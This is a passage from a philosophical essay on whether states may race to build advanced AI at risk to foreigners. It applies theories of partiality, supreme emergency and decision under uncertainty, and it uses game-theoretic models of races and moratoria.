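In 1984 the philosopher Shelly Kagan argued that letting people give extra weight to their own interests, with no other limit, permits far too much. Most people think that nobody has to give up $10,000 to save a stranger's life, so the weight, M, must be large enough to let us keep the money. But then M is also large enough to let a man kill his rich uncle to inherit $10,000. Both cases set $10,000 for the agent against someone else's life, and Scheffler's permission depends only on the size of each loss, not on who causes it.

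In both the hospital case and the factory case, the government saves 100 citizens and 500 foreigners die, so any k that permits the hospital also permits the factory.

Scheffler replied, in a later essay included in the revised edition of his book, that the two sums of money are not worth the same to the agent. The man who kills his uncle gets the $10,000 together with horror, shame and the risk of prison, so he gives up much less by leaving his uncle alone than he would by handing over money he already has. Scheffler considers the objection that a killer without qualms would escape many of these burdens, and answers that a lack of qualms does not show that killing is good for the killer. Even if this answer works for individuals, it does little for states, because a government has no conscience and a powerful one may never be punished for what it does abroad.

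Scheffler's next argument works better for governments. If people routinely killed for profit, the result would be something like a war of all against all, whereas a world in which people routinely keep their money is just the unhappy one we live in. But under his permission, each act is judged separately, and no single killing has such terrible effects. He suggests that we could judge general rules instead. A rule that let every government kill five foreigners to save one citizen would be bad for the citizens of every country, since each country's citizens are foreigners to all the others.

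He also proposes changing the permission to what he calls a no-harm version, which lets people give extra weight to their own interests only if they do not harm others in pursuit of ends that are not best overall. This would allow the nephew to keep his savings but not to kill his uncle.

Scheffler once rejected the no-harm version as unstable, because any reason to forbid harming people for gain seemed also to be a reason to forbid harming them to prevent greater harm. That would bring back the full constraint, which he finds hard to justify. He later decided that some reasons support only the rule against harming for gain. Prohibitions on harming are easier to teach and obey than demands to prevent harm, so they are a sensible way to decide which self-interested behaviour to allow. This does not show that causing harm is wrong when it is best overall. Scheffler thinks this argument has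 considerable force, but accepts that some readers will find the case for the no-harm version incomplete.

Under the no-harm version, a state whose racing harms foreigners may give its own citizens no extra weight, so it may race only if that is best for the world when everybody counts equally. Threshold deontology is stricter still, because its constraint against harm holds until the good at stake is many times greater than the harm. National partiality can therefore permit more racing only if endangering foreigners does not count as harming them, or if the bare-weight version is right.

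### The break-even condition

The danger each weight would allow can be calculated. Let n be the number of compatriots and W the world's population. If the rival wins the race, each compatriot loses a share f of the value of a life, so f = 0.5 means losing half of what makes life worth living. Compared with the best alternative, racing lowers the chance that the rival wins by dq and raises the chance that everyone dies by dp.

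Racing then gives compatriots a benefit worth n·f·dq lives, but it also costs them n·dp expected deaths. It costs foreigners (W − n)·dp expected deaths. On Scheffler's test, the state may race if foreigners lose no more than k times what its citizens gain on balance:

dp·(W − n) ≤ k·(n·f·dq − n·dp).

Moving the deaths of compatriots to the left gives

k·n·f·dq ≥ dp·(k·n + W − n),

and dividing by dq and by the bracket gives the highest acceptable ratio of added extinction risk to reduced risk of a rival's victory:

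dp/dq ≤ k·n·f ÷ (k·n + W − n).

For illustration, let n be 0.34 billion, roughly the population of the United States, W be 8.2 billion and f be 0.5. These values are not estimates of what would happen if a rival won. The model assumes that foreigners would lose nothing if a rival won, and that a chance of death counts in proportion to its probability, which many deontologists dispute. The last column of the table shows how much extinction risk the state could add if racing made the rival's victory ten percentage points less likely.

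| Weight on each compatriot (k) | Highest acceptable dp/dq | Highest added risk for a ten-point cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.2 points |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.4 points |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.9 points |
| 10 | 0.15 | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 0.41 | 4.1 points |
| Foreigners count for nothing | 0.50 | 5.0 points |

If a state counts everyone equally, racing is justified only if it reduces the chance of the rival's victory by about 48 percentage points for each point of extinction risk it adds. If the state gives each citizen ten times the weight of a foreigner (k = 10), the required reduction is between six and seven points. It is still two points if the state gives foreigners no weight at all.

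The limit levels off because a catastrophe would kill compatriots too. When k is 1, the limit is f·n/W. As k grows, foreigners count for less, and the limit approaches f, the point at which racing harms the state's own citizens as much as it benefits them. Partiality can therefore raise the limit by a factor of at most W/n, about 24 here.

Suppose again that racing cuts the rival's chance of winning by ten points, which is worth 17 million lives to the state's citizens. If racing also adds one point of extinction risk, citizens lose 3.4 million lives in expectation and foreigners lose 78.6 million. The citizens' net gain is 13.6 million, so the state must count each citizen about 5.8 times as much as a foreigner to justify racing. If the added risk is four points, the citizens' net gain shrinks to 3.4 million, foreigners lose 314 million, and the required weight k rises to about 92. At five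 points the citizens gain nothing, and no weight is large enough to justify racing.

The model also yields an answer to the question Scheffler left open about sacrifices that morality can never require. Suppose a state need never let its citizens suffer a rival's victory, however many foreigners would die to prevent it. This amounts to giving foreigners no weight, and the limit is still 0.5. Even if the rival's victory were as bad as death for every citizen, so that f was 1, the state could add at most one point of extinction risk for its citizens' sake for each point it took off the rival's chance of victory.

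This protection for foreigners exists only because they share their fate with the racing state's citizens. If the disaster killed everyone abroad and spared the state that raced, the limit would be k·n·f ÷ (W − n), which grows without bound as k increases. With k at 100 it is about 2.2, so the state would be permitted to add about two percentage points to the chance that everyone else dies in order to cut its rival's chance of winning by one point. When a racing state expects to escape the disaster, as in a war fought mainly abroad, weighing its own interests gives foreigners little protection. They would have to rely on a constraint or a ceiling.

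#### Other countries and other options

If one state may give its citizens extra weight, its rival may give its own citizens the same weight. The formula is more permissive for larger countries, because more of the people at risk would also benefit. With k at 10, the limit for a country of 1.4 billion, roughly the size of China, is 0.34, more than twice the American figure. So if the United States may weight its citizens tenfold, China may expose everyone, including Americans, to more than twice as much danger as the United States may, for the same reduction in its rival's chances.

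Scheffler's test also compares racing with every available alternative, and this can change the verdict. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government can stop its AI programme, continue it carefully, or race:

| Policy | Chance that the rival wins | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 60% | 3% |
| Continue carefully | 45% | 3.5% |
| Race | 40% | 5% |

Compared with stopping, racing raises extinction risk by two percentage points and lowers the rival's chance by 20. The ratio of the two is 0.10, which is acceptable when k is 10. Compared with careful development, racing raises the risk by 1.5 points and lowers the rival's chance by only five. That ratio is 0.30, twice the limit, so the state may not race, though it may continue developing carefully.

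Lazar argues that a theory of permissions should leave room for comparing an act only with doing nothing, rather than with every other option. He imagines someone who can save five people from a burning building by suffering moderate burns, and could save five more by also suffering some light bruising. If she may stay outside, may she go in and save only five? Anyone who compares all the options will say no. Lazar suspects that the conventional view is that she may, because morality did not require her to go in at all. He does not settle the question.

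A government that reasoned in the second way could compare racing with stopping, ignore the careful programme and race. But unlike the rescuer, who endangers no one by saving only five, a government that races when it could proceed carefully exposes the whole world to additional danger. So whatever we think about rescuers, it seems that states should compare racing with the careful programme.

#### Adding a ceiling

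A ceiling removes the extra weight on citizens' lives once foreigners' losses pass a certain level. Suppose that expected deaths count towards the ceiling just as certain deaths do, though this is doubtful. Let k be 10, and suppose racing cuts the rival's chance of winning by ten percentage points, so that the weight alone would allow 1.5 points of added extinction risk. If the ceiling is 50 million foreign lives, an added risk of about 0.64 points reaches it. If racing adds more risk than that, everyone counts equally and the limit on added risk falls to 0.2 points, so the state may not race.

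With a ceiling of one million lives, the permission lapses when racing adds a risk of about one in 8,000. Racing would still be acceptable up to an added risk of 0.2 percentage points, because up to there it does more good than harm even when everyone counts equally. A low ceiling therefore has the same effect in an AI race as having no permission to favour citizens at all. National partiality can have much of a role only if the ceiling is in the tens of millions or expected deaths don't count towards it.

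### When foreigners lose too

The assumption that foreigners lose nothing if the rival wins is unrealistic, and it makes racing look worse than it may be. Let g be the average share of a life's value that each foreigner would lose. Racing now benefits foreigners as well, and the limit becomes

dp/dq ≤ (k·n·f + (W − n)·g) ÷ (k·n + W − n).

This is an average of f and g, and giving compatriots more weight moves it towards f. If g is 0.1 and the other figures stay the same, the limit is about 0.12 when everyone counts equally and 0.22 when k is 10. It is still 0.5 when foreigners count for nothing, so partiality can now raise it only about fourfold.

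If foreigners would lose as much as compatriots, g equals f and the limit is 0.5 for any k. A state that fears a worldwide disaster therefore does not need to claim any special permission to favour its own citizens.

Counting future generations has a less predictable effect, because it can add to the losses from both extinction and the rival's rule. Extinction would prevent future people from living at all. If the rival's rule would be permanent and would spoil future lives in the same proportion as present ones, both losses grow by the same factor and the limit does not change. If people would eventually escape that rule, the limit falls, because extinction is permanent.

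Some foreigners might also gain from the rival's victory, most obviously the rival's own citizens. Suppose the rival has 1.4 billion citizens, each would gain an eighth of a life's value, and other foreigners would be unaffected. The total gain would be worth 175 million lives, slightly more than the 170 million that the racing state's citizens would lose. If everyone counted equally, racing would then be worse than the alternative even if it added no risk of extinction, and the state could justify it only by giving its own citizens extra weight.

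## Whether fear of a rival's victory can lift the constraint against endangering foreigners

A state cannot justify breaking the constraint against endangering foreigners by giving extra weight to its own citizens, but its government can still argue that losing the race would be a catastrophe large enough to lift the constraint. Governments made similar arguments for bombing German cities and for nuclear deterrence. The conditions philosophers set for accepting those arguments apply equally to an AI race.

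### Walzer's supreme emergency

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political theorist Michael Walzer holds that soldiers may not deliberately attack civilians, even to shorten a war. He allows one exception, which he calls a supreme emergency, Winston Churchill's phrase. The danger must be imminent and of an unusually grave kind, such as the enslavement or massacre of a people. Imminent defeat in an ordinary war is not grave enough to qualify.

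Walzer's main example is Britain in late 1940. France had fallen, Britain had few allies still fighting, and bombers were its only way to attack Germany itself. They could rarely hit anything smaller than a city, so the government told crews to aim at city centres. Walzer thinks this was defensible while a Nazi victory seemed likely and Britain had no other way to prevent it. But the bombing grew heavier long after the Soviet Union and the United States had entered the war. Most of the civilians it killed died in those later years, and Walzer finds no excuse for their deaths.

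Nobody in 1940 could be sure that the bombing would work, or that Britain would lose without it. Walzer therefore treats the decision as a wager of a definite crime, the killing of innocent people, against an evil too large to measure. He says the government must have studied the case as closely as it could, and its fear must not be hysterical or self-serving. If there is a reasonable chance of another way out, the government must take that chance instead.

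The British risked a terrible but limited harm. A government that races risks killing everyone, so racing, like a rival's victory, could bring an evil too large to measure. The physicist Arthur Compton considered a similar risk when some scientists feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote his view that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". They call this position extreme and don't rely on it in their own argument. But Compton had the same enemy in mind as Walzer, and he thought that even a Nazi victory could not justify risking extinction.

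Defenders of racing may find the demand for imminence too strict. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes Aschenbrenner's warning that a country a few months behind on AGI could stay behind permanently. If so, a government that waited until defeat was close would have waited too long. This is a fair point, but the demand for imminence is partly a safeguard, because a government that acts years in advance knows less about what its rival will do and usually has more alternatives. If it may act before the danger is close, it should have to look harder for those alternatives.

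Whether defeat would be grave enough to lift the constraint depends on what the rival would do with its victory. Permanent totalitarian rule over other countries would resemble the evil Walzer had in mind, but losing markets, influence or military superiority would not. China could also lead in AI without ruling other countries, much as the United States has led until now. A government that appeals to a supreme emergency therefore has to say which of these outcomes it fears and why it expects it.

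#### Rawls's narrower exception

Nazism threatened many nations, so Britain could appeal to more than its own survival. Walzer argues, with open hesitation, that a state may kill innocent people even when it is the only one in danger. He accepts that an individual may not kill a bystander to save her own life, and he finds it hard to explain why a political community may kill innocent people to save itself. He bases his answer on the special value of the community's survival and freedom.

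John Rawls defended a narrower exception in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He agreed that Britain could claim it for a time after the fall of France, because Nazism threatened civilised life everywhere and the future of constitutional democracy was at stake. A threat to the survival of a single state would not be enough.

Aschenbrenner's appeal to the survival of the free world fits Rawls's version well, provided that racing would protect constitutional democracy. Katzke and Futerman doubt that it would. They argue that a system strong enough to dominate other states would also give whoever controlled it, perhaps one company or one part of the security services, a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country, making a coup far more likely. A race would also require speed and secrecy, leaving the public little say. If they are right, the United States could win the race and still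 lose the institutions that entitled it to Rawls's exception.

#### Why only states?

The philosophers C. A. J. Coady and Daniel Statman object that the exception favours states over other groups. A stateless people or a religious minority can also face massacre, and if a community's survival is what matters, such a group has as good a claim as any government to attack innocent people. Yet few people who would grant the exception to Churchill would grant it to a terrorist organisation.

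Even among states, the exception is hard to limit to one side of an AI race. Katzke and Futerman point out that American advocates of racing have given China and Russia clear reasons to fear for their security. In 2024 Dario Amodei wrote that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. If fear of subjugation frees Washington from the constraint, it also frees Beijing, and each government's racing then confirms the other's fears. Most countries cannot race, and their people would be exposed to the danger from both sides.

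### A catastrophe for whom

The claim that losing would be a catastrophe can mean that the rival's victory would be catastrophic for the state's own citizens, whatever it meant for others (the partial version), or for people nearly everywhere (the impartial version).

A government that defends racing on impartial grounds still has to show that racing would leave the people it endangers better off. One check is whether people in countries such as Brazil or Nigeria would want the United States to race on their behalf if they knew the risks. A government that never asks them has little basis for assuming that they would.

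The partial version needs to explain why a disaster for one nation should release its government from a constraint that protects everyone else. A 2025 argument by the philosopher Jörg Löschke might seem to supply an explanation. Most threshold deontologists assume that a threshold is the same for every agent, but Löschke argues that it can be agent-relative, or differ between agents, and that friendship is one reason why.

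Löschke's example comes from the film *Death in Brunswick*. Carl, a cook, is holding a long fork when a colleague lunges at him and is fatally impaled on it. Carl begs his best friend, Dave, not to call the police. Dave hides the body in somebody else's grave, and he and Carl later lie to the dead man's widow. Löschke thinks there are good reasons to say that Dave was morally required to help, although a stranger who did the same would have acted wrongly.

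Löschke defines a moral catastrophe as an outcome bad enough to release someone from a particular constraint, so an outcome that permits lying can be far less bad than one that permits torture. He assumes that undeserved harm to good people is unjust. Dave has experienced Carl's good qualities himself, so he can reasonably judge that going to prison for an accident would be a catastrophe for Carl. A stranger could only read or hear about those qualities, and Löschke holds that acquaintance with someone's character gives greater certainty than reports do. Because a mistake about a threshold is so serious, reports would hardly ever be enough.

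The argument doesn't excuse every favour. A politician may not give his children government jobs they are unqualified for, because going without those jobs would not be a catastrophe for them.

Löschke writes about friends and does not extend his argument to nations. Someone who did could say that a rival's victory is a catastrophe relative to American officials, because of their tie to Americans. But no official personally knows all 340 million Americans, and she learns nothing special about someone's character from sharing his nationality. She can know in general terms that most of her fellow citizens do not deserve to live under tyranny, and she also knows that most foreigners do not deserve to die.

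A defender could drop the part about character and base the threshold on a government's obligations to its citizens. That would be a different theory, and it would have to explain why those obligations release a government from a constraint that protects others, when a lawyer's obligations to her client do not release her from one. Dave deceived a widow and mistreated a grave for Carl's sake, but he did not kill anyone. More serious constraints have higher thresholds, so even a good argument about friends who lie for each other would be weak support for exposing billions of people to a risk of death.

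### Kavka's choice between disasters

In the 1980s the philosopher Gregory Kavka studied a choice that looks more like an AI race than the bombing of Germany does. If the United States kept its nuclear weapons, deterrence might fail and lead to nuclear war. If it disarmed alone, the Soviet Union might dominate it. Nobody had reliable figures for how likely or how bad either disaster would be. Kavka proposed a disaster avoidance principle, under which it is rational in such a case to choose the option least likely to lead to either disaster. He thought this favoured keeping the weapons, because Soviet domination after disarmament seemed more likely than war under deterrence.

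Kavka restricted the principle to choices that meet several conditions. The person choosing must be able to say which disaster is more likely, even without exact probabilities, and the difference in likelihood must not be trivial. Both disasters must be extremely bad and of roughly the same magnitude. The differences among the other possible outcomes must be small by comparison, and the choice must not be one in a long series of similar gambles.

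Katzke and Futerman give an example to which Kavka's principle seems to apply. The United States is about to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at almost every mental task, and believes there is a 10% chance that it will lose control of the system. If it holds back, it believes there is a 20% chance that China will build one. It considers that outcome as bad as losing control itself, whether China loses control or gains a decisive military advantage. By these estimates, building halves the risk of disaster, so the principle favours it. Katzke and Futerman agree that a state concerned above all with its own survival would build.

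This result depends on the assumption that the disasters are equally bad. If the whole 20% risk were of Chinese domination, and extinction were more than twice as bad, going ahead would have the worse expected outcome. Americans who dread Chinese rule might deny that extinction is that much worse. But for a farmer in Kenya, whose life might hardly change if China dominated the United States, extinction would be vastly worse. The condition that the disasters be similarly bad can therefore hold for the racing state's citizens but not for most of the people it endangers.

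Kavka's principle is also for single choices, whereas racing involves a new gamble with each generation of systems. It is a principle of rational choice, and a policy can be rational for a government and still wrong the foreigners who bear the risk. Even as advice to a self-interested state, the principle favours racing only if no other option, such as an agreement with the rival, would make disaster less likely than racing would.

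### Whether racing is the only way out

An emergency justifies breaking a constraint only if the danger is terrible, breaking the constraint has a reasonable chance of averting it, and no less harmful act could avert it. Walzer's discussion of Hiroshima shows how a government can overlook a less harmful alternative. American leaders compared the atomic bomb with an invasion of Japan that they expected to kill many more people. Walzer objected that the invasion seemed necessary only because they had demanded unconditional surrender, when they could have offered terms.

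Advocates of racing often reply that no such offer could work, because the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. In such a game, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Each government would then have a reason to cheat on an agreement to hold back, so the agreement would collapse.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum challenge this with a series of payoff tables. They start from four assumptions that usually motivate racing: AGI is feasible soon, controlling it first brings a decisive strategic advantage, national security depends on who gets that advantage, and a rival is racing or likely to race. The figures below are one state's payoffs at each stage of their argument. Only the order of the figures matters.

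| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Only this state races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner will dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

They lower the payoff for a mutual race because racing could cause many kinds of catastrophe and weakens safety research. Testing a system for dangerous behaviour is of little use to a government that cannot risk stopping if the system fails. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems. They also lower the payoff for racing alone because the winner's lead may not last. A rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centres that run it.

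The change in the last row matters most. In the third row, a state still never does worse by racing. If the rival holds back, the state gets 3 either way, and if the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The case for restraint therefore depends on the benefits of cooperation, such as shared safety standards and a lower risk of war. If we take the last row's figures literally, a state should hold back when it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the rival will too.

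Katzke and Futerman reach a similar result from fewer assumptions. They suppose that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. Racing then risks disaster at each stage. A rival may attack before the system is finished, the winner may lose control of it, and even a controlled system may destroy democracy at home. Spying adds to the danger because a rival that can steal the research keeps pace, while one that cannot has more reason to attack. They conclude that an AI race is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same.

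They also say that any non-negligible chance of such disasters is enough to make both states prefer mutual restraint, which is too quick. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* includes a simple model of how large the chance has to be. Let V be the value of winning with a system under control, D the badness of losing control, and p the chance that the winner loses control. If neither side builds, both get 0. A state that builds while its rival holds back can expect (1 − p)·V − p·D, so it has no reason to break an agreement when

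p > V ÷ (V + D).

If a rival is not building, a state does better to hold back only when p, the probability that building leads to loss of control, is high enough. If losing control is only as bad as winning is good, p must exceed 50%, roughly the figure that Hunter Ash, an advocate of racing, thinks necessary. If it is nine times as bad, p need only exceed 10%. How bad it would be to lose to the rival does not affect these thresholds, because a state cannot lose to a rival that is not building. Trust matters when a state is unsure whether its rival will hold back. In the same model, losing to the rival is assumed to be as bad as winning is good, and each side is equally likely to win. If p is 10% and losing control is 20 times as bad as winning is good, a state should hold back only if it is at least 45% confident that its rival will.

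#### A model of a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, presents a more detailed model that allows for one state being ahead. Each of two states either pauses development of superintelligence or races. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, a figure based on surveys of experts, while a state that pauses and later wins has no such risk. Other variables are the size of one side's lead, how much better it is to win than to lose, and how uncertain the outcome is. The key variable is C, the cost of losing control, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1 and total defeat 0.

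Four situations can arise. In Safe Harmony, both states prefer to pause. In Trust, each will pause if it expects the other to. In Subversion, the leading state pauses while the lagging state races to catch up. In Preemption, both race, and no other outcome is stable.

Advocates of racing describe a situation of preemption, which arises most easily when the two states are nearly level. Suppose they are exactly level, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low. Under the model's formulas, racing is then the only stable outcome if C is below about 1.6. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual pause is also stable, and above 8.9 each state should pause whatever the other does. If victory is only 0.7 better than defeat, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

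These boundaries assume that a state considers only its own interests, and giving weight to foreigners can change whether it races. If the rival's victory would be half as bad as death for each citizen, then C is 1 for a state that cares about nobody else, and it races. Suppose instead that the state gives each foreigner a tenth of a citizen's weight, and that foreigners would lose nothing under the rival. C rises to about 5.6, and a mutual pause becomes stable. A state can therefore be in Preemption because it has ignored foreigners, and it can hardly use that to justify endangering them. If the rival's victory would be as bad for foreigners as for citizens, however, C stays at 1 and even an impartial state would race. Impartial fear of the rival's victory is therefore again a better justification than partial fear.

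The model has other limits, most of which Roussel and colleagues list. It includes only two states, each of which decides once, and neither can continue carefully instead of pausing or racing. They also argue that governments are coming to see the loss of control as more harmful, which would make a pause more likely. Much of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, including an executive order on AI safety by President Biden that Trump has since revoked.

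#### Whether the rival is racing

If China isn't racing, the United States doesn't need to race to stop it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, at least in public. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Washington's own conduct is mixed, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China. But a government might well hide a programme to build superintelligence first, and public statements are weak evidence either way.

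Rendall and colleagues warn that an American race could push China into one. Both countries would then risk losing the race, starting a war and losing control of the technology. They are more cautious than Katzke and Futerman about predicting war, because governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. They still think a government might attack if it saw its rival's AI improving itself rapidly.

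All these works favour restraint, but they are not independent of one another. Dung is an author of three of them and Hellrigel-Holderbaum of two. Two of Roussel's co-authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The works' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected researchers would be, though these ties don't make the arguments wrong.

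### If the rival races anyway

The argument for racing is strongest when the rival will race whatever anyone else does. Hunter Ash points out that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, which makes deterrence possible. He thinks building an AGI is the same act as using it. If a rival secretly built an AGI and kept it under control, a country that had held back would have no way to retaliate. Aschenbrenner adds that a treaty would be unstable because either side could gain so much by breaking it.

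The formulas of Roussel and colleagues give this argument some numerical support. The table below assumes that the two states are level in the race, that uncertainty is low, and that the risk is 15%, the figure Roussel and colleagues use.

| This state | The rival | Chance that the winner loses control | Chance that the rival wins safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0% | 50% |
| Races | Pauses | 12.3% | 18.2% |
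| Pauses | Races | 12.3% | 69.5% |
| Races | Races | 15.0% | 42.5% |

If the rival pauses, a state that races adds 12.3 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe and cuts the rival's chance of a safe victory by about 32 points. If the rival races, the state adds only 2.7 points of risk, because the rival would have created most of the danger anyway, and cuts the rival's chance of a safe victory by 27 points. Each point of added risk therefore cuts that chance by about ten points when the rival races, compared with fewer than three when it pauses.

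Fear of a rival's victory may still not lift the constraint. Suppose that losing control would kill everyone and that the rival's victory would cost everyone in the world half the value of a life. If a chance of death counts in proportion to its size, racing against a rival that also races protects the equivalent of about five lives for each expected death it adds. If the rival pauses, the ratio is about 1.3 to one. Five to one exceeds the two to one at which the average participant in the experiments by Nelkin and colleagues was undecided, but it is far below the 50 to one that Cook suggests. If the rival's victory would harm only the racing state's citizens, that ratio falls to about 0.2 to one.

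Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any rival is certain to race, and argue that a state that holds back can still influence its rival through deterrence or an agreement. In one proposal for deterrence, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, each state would threaten to sabotage or even attack any project that came close to superintelligence. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that a mistake about what was happening in a data centre could lead to missile strikes and then to nuclear war.

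An agreement would have to be verifiable, and governments often reject arms control because inspectors might learn too much. Katzke and Futerman think that limits on AI in general would fail for this reason. They are more hopeful about limits on superintelligence alone, since building it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. If both sides prefer mutual restraint, each needs only enough confidence that the other is complying, so inspections could be imperfect. But better algorithms may eventually make the largest data centres unnecessary, so an agreement might allow years of safety research without solving the problem permanently.

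A government's claim that it had to race is weak while these alternatives remain untried, though it would be much stronger if the government exhausted them. Washington and Beijing agreed on talks in 2026 but have not announced any attempt to use them to negotiate a limit on the pace of development.

Aschenbrenner also argues for an American lead on safety grounds, since he accepts that losing control is a serious danger. He thinks the United States should build a healthy lead so that it can later "cash in" part of it, slowing down at the critical moment to make its systems safe. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. If the alternative were a reckless rival in the lead, a careful leader could make everyone safer, including foreigners.

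Rendall and colleagues raise doubts about this plan. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a war, and then accept American terms or let itself be disarmed. The plan also depends on a government that wants to use its lead to work on safety, and they find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would pursue the goals its makers intended. Aschenbrenner's argument could at most excuse a government that was prepared to slow down before its systems became too dangerous to control, even if that meant losing most of its lead.

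## Whether a chance of catastrophe can count as reaching the threshold

In the bomb examples, the police know how many people will die if they do nothing. A government in an AI race may believe that a rival's victory would be a catastrophe, or that its own haste could cause one, but it can only estimate the chance of either. Before it can apply a threshold of a million lives, it has to compare a million certain deaths with a disaster that may never happen.

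The comparison matters both for the constraint against endangering foreigners and for the state's permission to favour its own citizens.

### Expected deaths and actual deaths

Suppose a constraint gives way when a million lives are at stake. In each of two cases, a government can prevent a disaster only by breaking the constraint, and breaking it is sure to work. If the government keeps to the constraint, the first disaster is certain to kill 500,000 people, while the second has a 1% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive and a 99% chance of killing nobody.

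The government could ask whether the expected deaths, meaning the number who would die multiplied by the probability that they do, reach the threshold of a million. The certain disaster falls short with 500,000 expected deaths, while the possible extinction far exceeds the threshold with 82 million.

Alternatively, the government could ask how likely it is that at least a million people will die. That probability is zero for the certain disaster and 1% for the possible extinction. Expected deaths can sometimes make a disaster look less serious than this probability does. A 60% chance of losing 1.2 million people means only 720,000 expected deaths, even though more than a million people will probably die.

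The government should not always do what will probably turn out to have been right. Under that rule, a 1% chance of catastrophe could never lift a constraint, because 99 times out of 100 there would be no disaster to prevent. The philosopher Frank Jackson invented a case that shows why the rule is wrong, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* retells it. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will probably relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, and Jill cannot tell which is which. She should clearly prescribe A, although she is certain that one of the other drugs would be better.

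In Jackson's case, what Jill ought to do depends on how bad each outcome would be as well as how likely it is. A government can likewise have good reason to guard against a disaster that will probably never happen. The case does not settle whether that reason is strong enough to lift a constraint.

### Four rules on one example

A threshold deontologist could adopt any of four rules. The table applies them to the two disasters, with a threshold of a million lives.

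| Rule | The constraint gives way when | Certain loss of 500,000 | 1% chance that 8.2 billion die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | Expected deaths are at least a million | No | Yes |
| Minimum probability | There is at least a 5% chance that a million or more die | No | No |
| Size alone | There is any chance that a million or more die | No | Yes |
| Bounded value | Preventing the loss, worth at most 100, outweighs a violation that costs 1,000 | No | No |

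The certain loss fails under every rule, so the rules differ here only over the possible extinction.

#### Expected deaths

Under the expected-deaths rule, a 1% chance of a loss weighs a hundredth as much as the certain loss. Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, calls this principle linear discounting and argues that deontologists can accept it. Its most familiar defence is that people who follow it do best in the long run. Deontologists cannot rely on this defence, because they do not think good long-run results justify breaking constraints. The defence is weaker still for extinction, because nobody would be left for later gains to offset the loss.

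Lazar rejects this for a different reason. A probability already reflects the evidence, so he thinks only a point about evidence could justify discounting an outcome other than in proportion to its probability. If someone feels that a likely wrong is especially bad, that feeling is about the wrong itself and belongs in the value she gives to that outcome.

Besides linear discounting, the expected-deaths rule assumes that every death counts equally, which makes 8.2 billion deaths 8,200 times as bad as a million. This assumption is natural, but together with linear discounting it lets a government break the constraint to prevent a 1-in-8,200 chance of extinction. The government would then have about a 99.99% chance of wronging someone to prevent a disaster that was never going to happen. Many people would balk even at much better odds, as participants did in the experiments by Nelkin and colleagues.

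#### A minimum probability

A minimum probability of 5% prevents a government from breaking constraints over remote dangers. However, it has the strange result that a government may break a constraint to prevent a 5% chance of a million deaths (50,000 expected deaths) but not to prevent a 4.9% chance that everyone dies (about 400 million expected deaths).

Lazar sees a further problem with ignoring improbable outcomes, which is that a more probable outcome can be divided into improbable ones. A firefighter deciding whether to start a controlled burn might ignore any outcome with a probability below 1%. If the weather turns, the fire will spread to the town. He could divide "the weather turns" into separate outcomes for each wind speed and temperature, until each fell below 1%. A government with a higher cutoff could likewise split an 8% chance of catastrophe into a 4% chance of losing control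 of AI and a 4% chance of war, and ignore both.

The rule in the table avoids this, because it adds up every way in which a million or more people could die. But its verdict on the same conduct can still change with how a government groups its own acts. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, shows this with a donor who believes that artistic masterpieces outweigh any amount of lesser good, but who disregards chances below some minimum. She has $20,000 to give away and meets two struggling artists, who each need $10,000 and each have slightly less than the minimum chance of producing a masterpiece. Each gift is a mistake when considered separately, because the money would do more good for the poor, but she ought to make both when they are considered together, because their combined chance of producing a masterpiece exceeds the minimum.

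Suppose two programmes each break the constraint and each lower the chance of extinction by three percentage points. If the minimum reduction is five percentage points, neither programme is permissible alone, but a single programme that did both things would be. Officials could therefore make the violations permissible by merging the two budgets.

Critics also object that anyone who ignores small chances will sometimes have no reason to choose a plainly better option. If a government ignored every chance below 5%, it would be indifferent between a plan with a 4% risk of extinction and an otherwise identical plan with none. A defender can reply that small chances count in ordinary decisions but can't lift constraints. Similarly, a suspicion that would justify an investigation is not enough for a conviction. This reply seems good, but it doesn't explain why the minimum should be 5% rather than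 1%, and a 4% risk would count if the minimum were 1%.

#### Size alone

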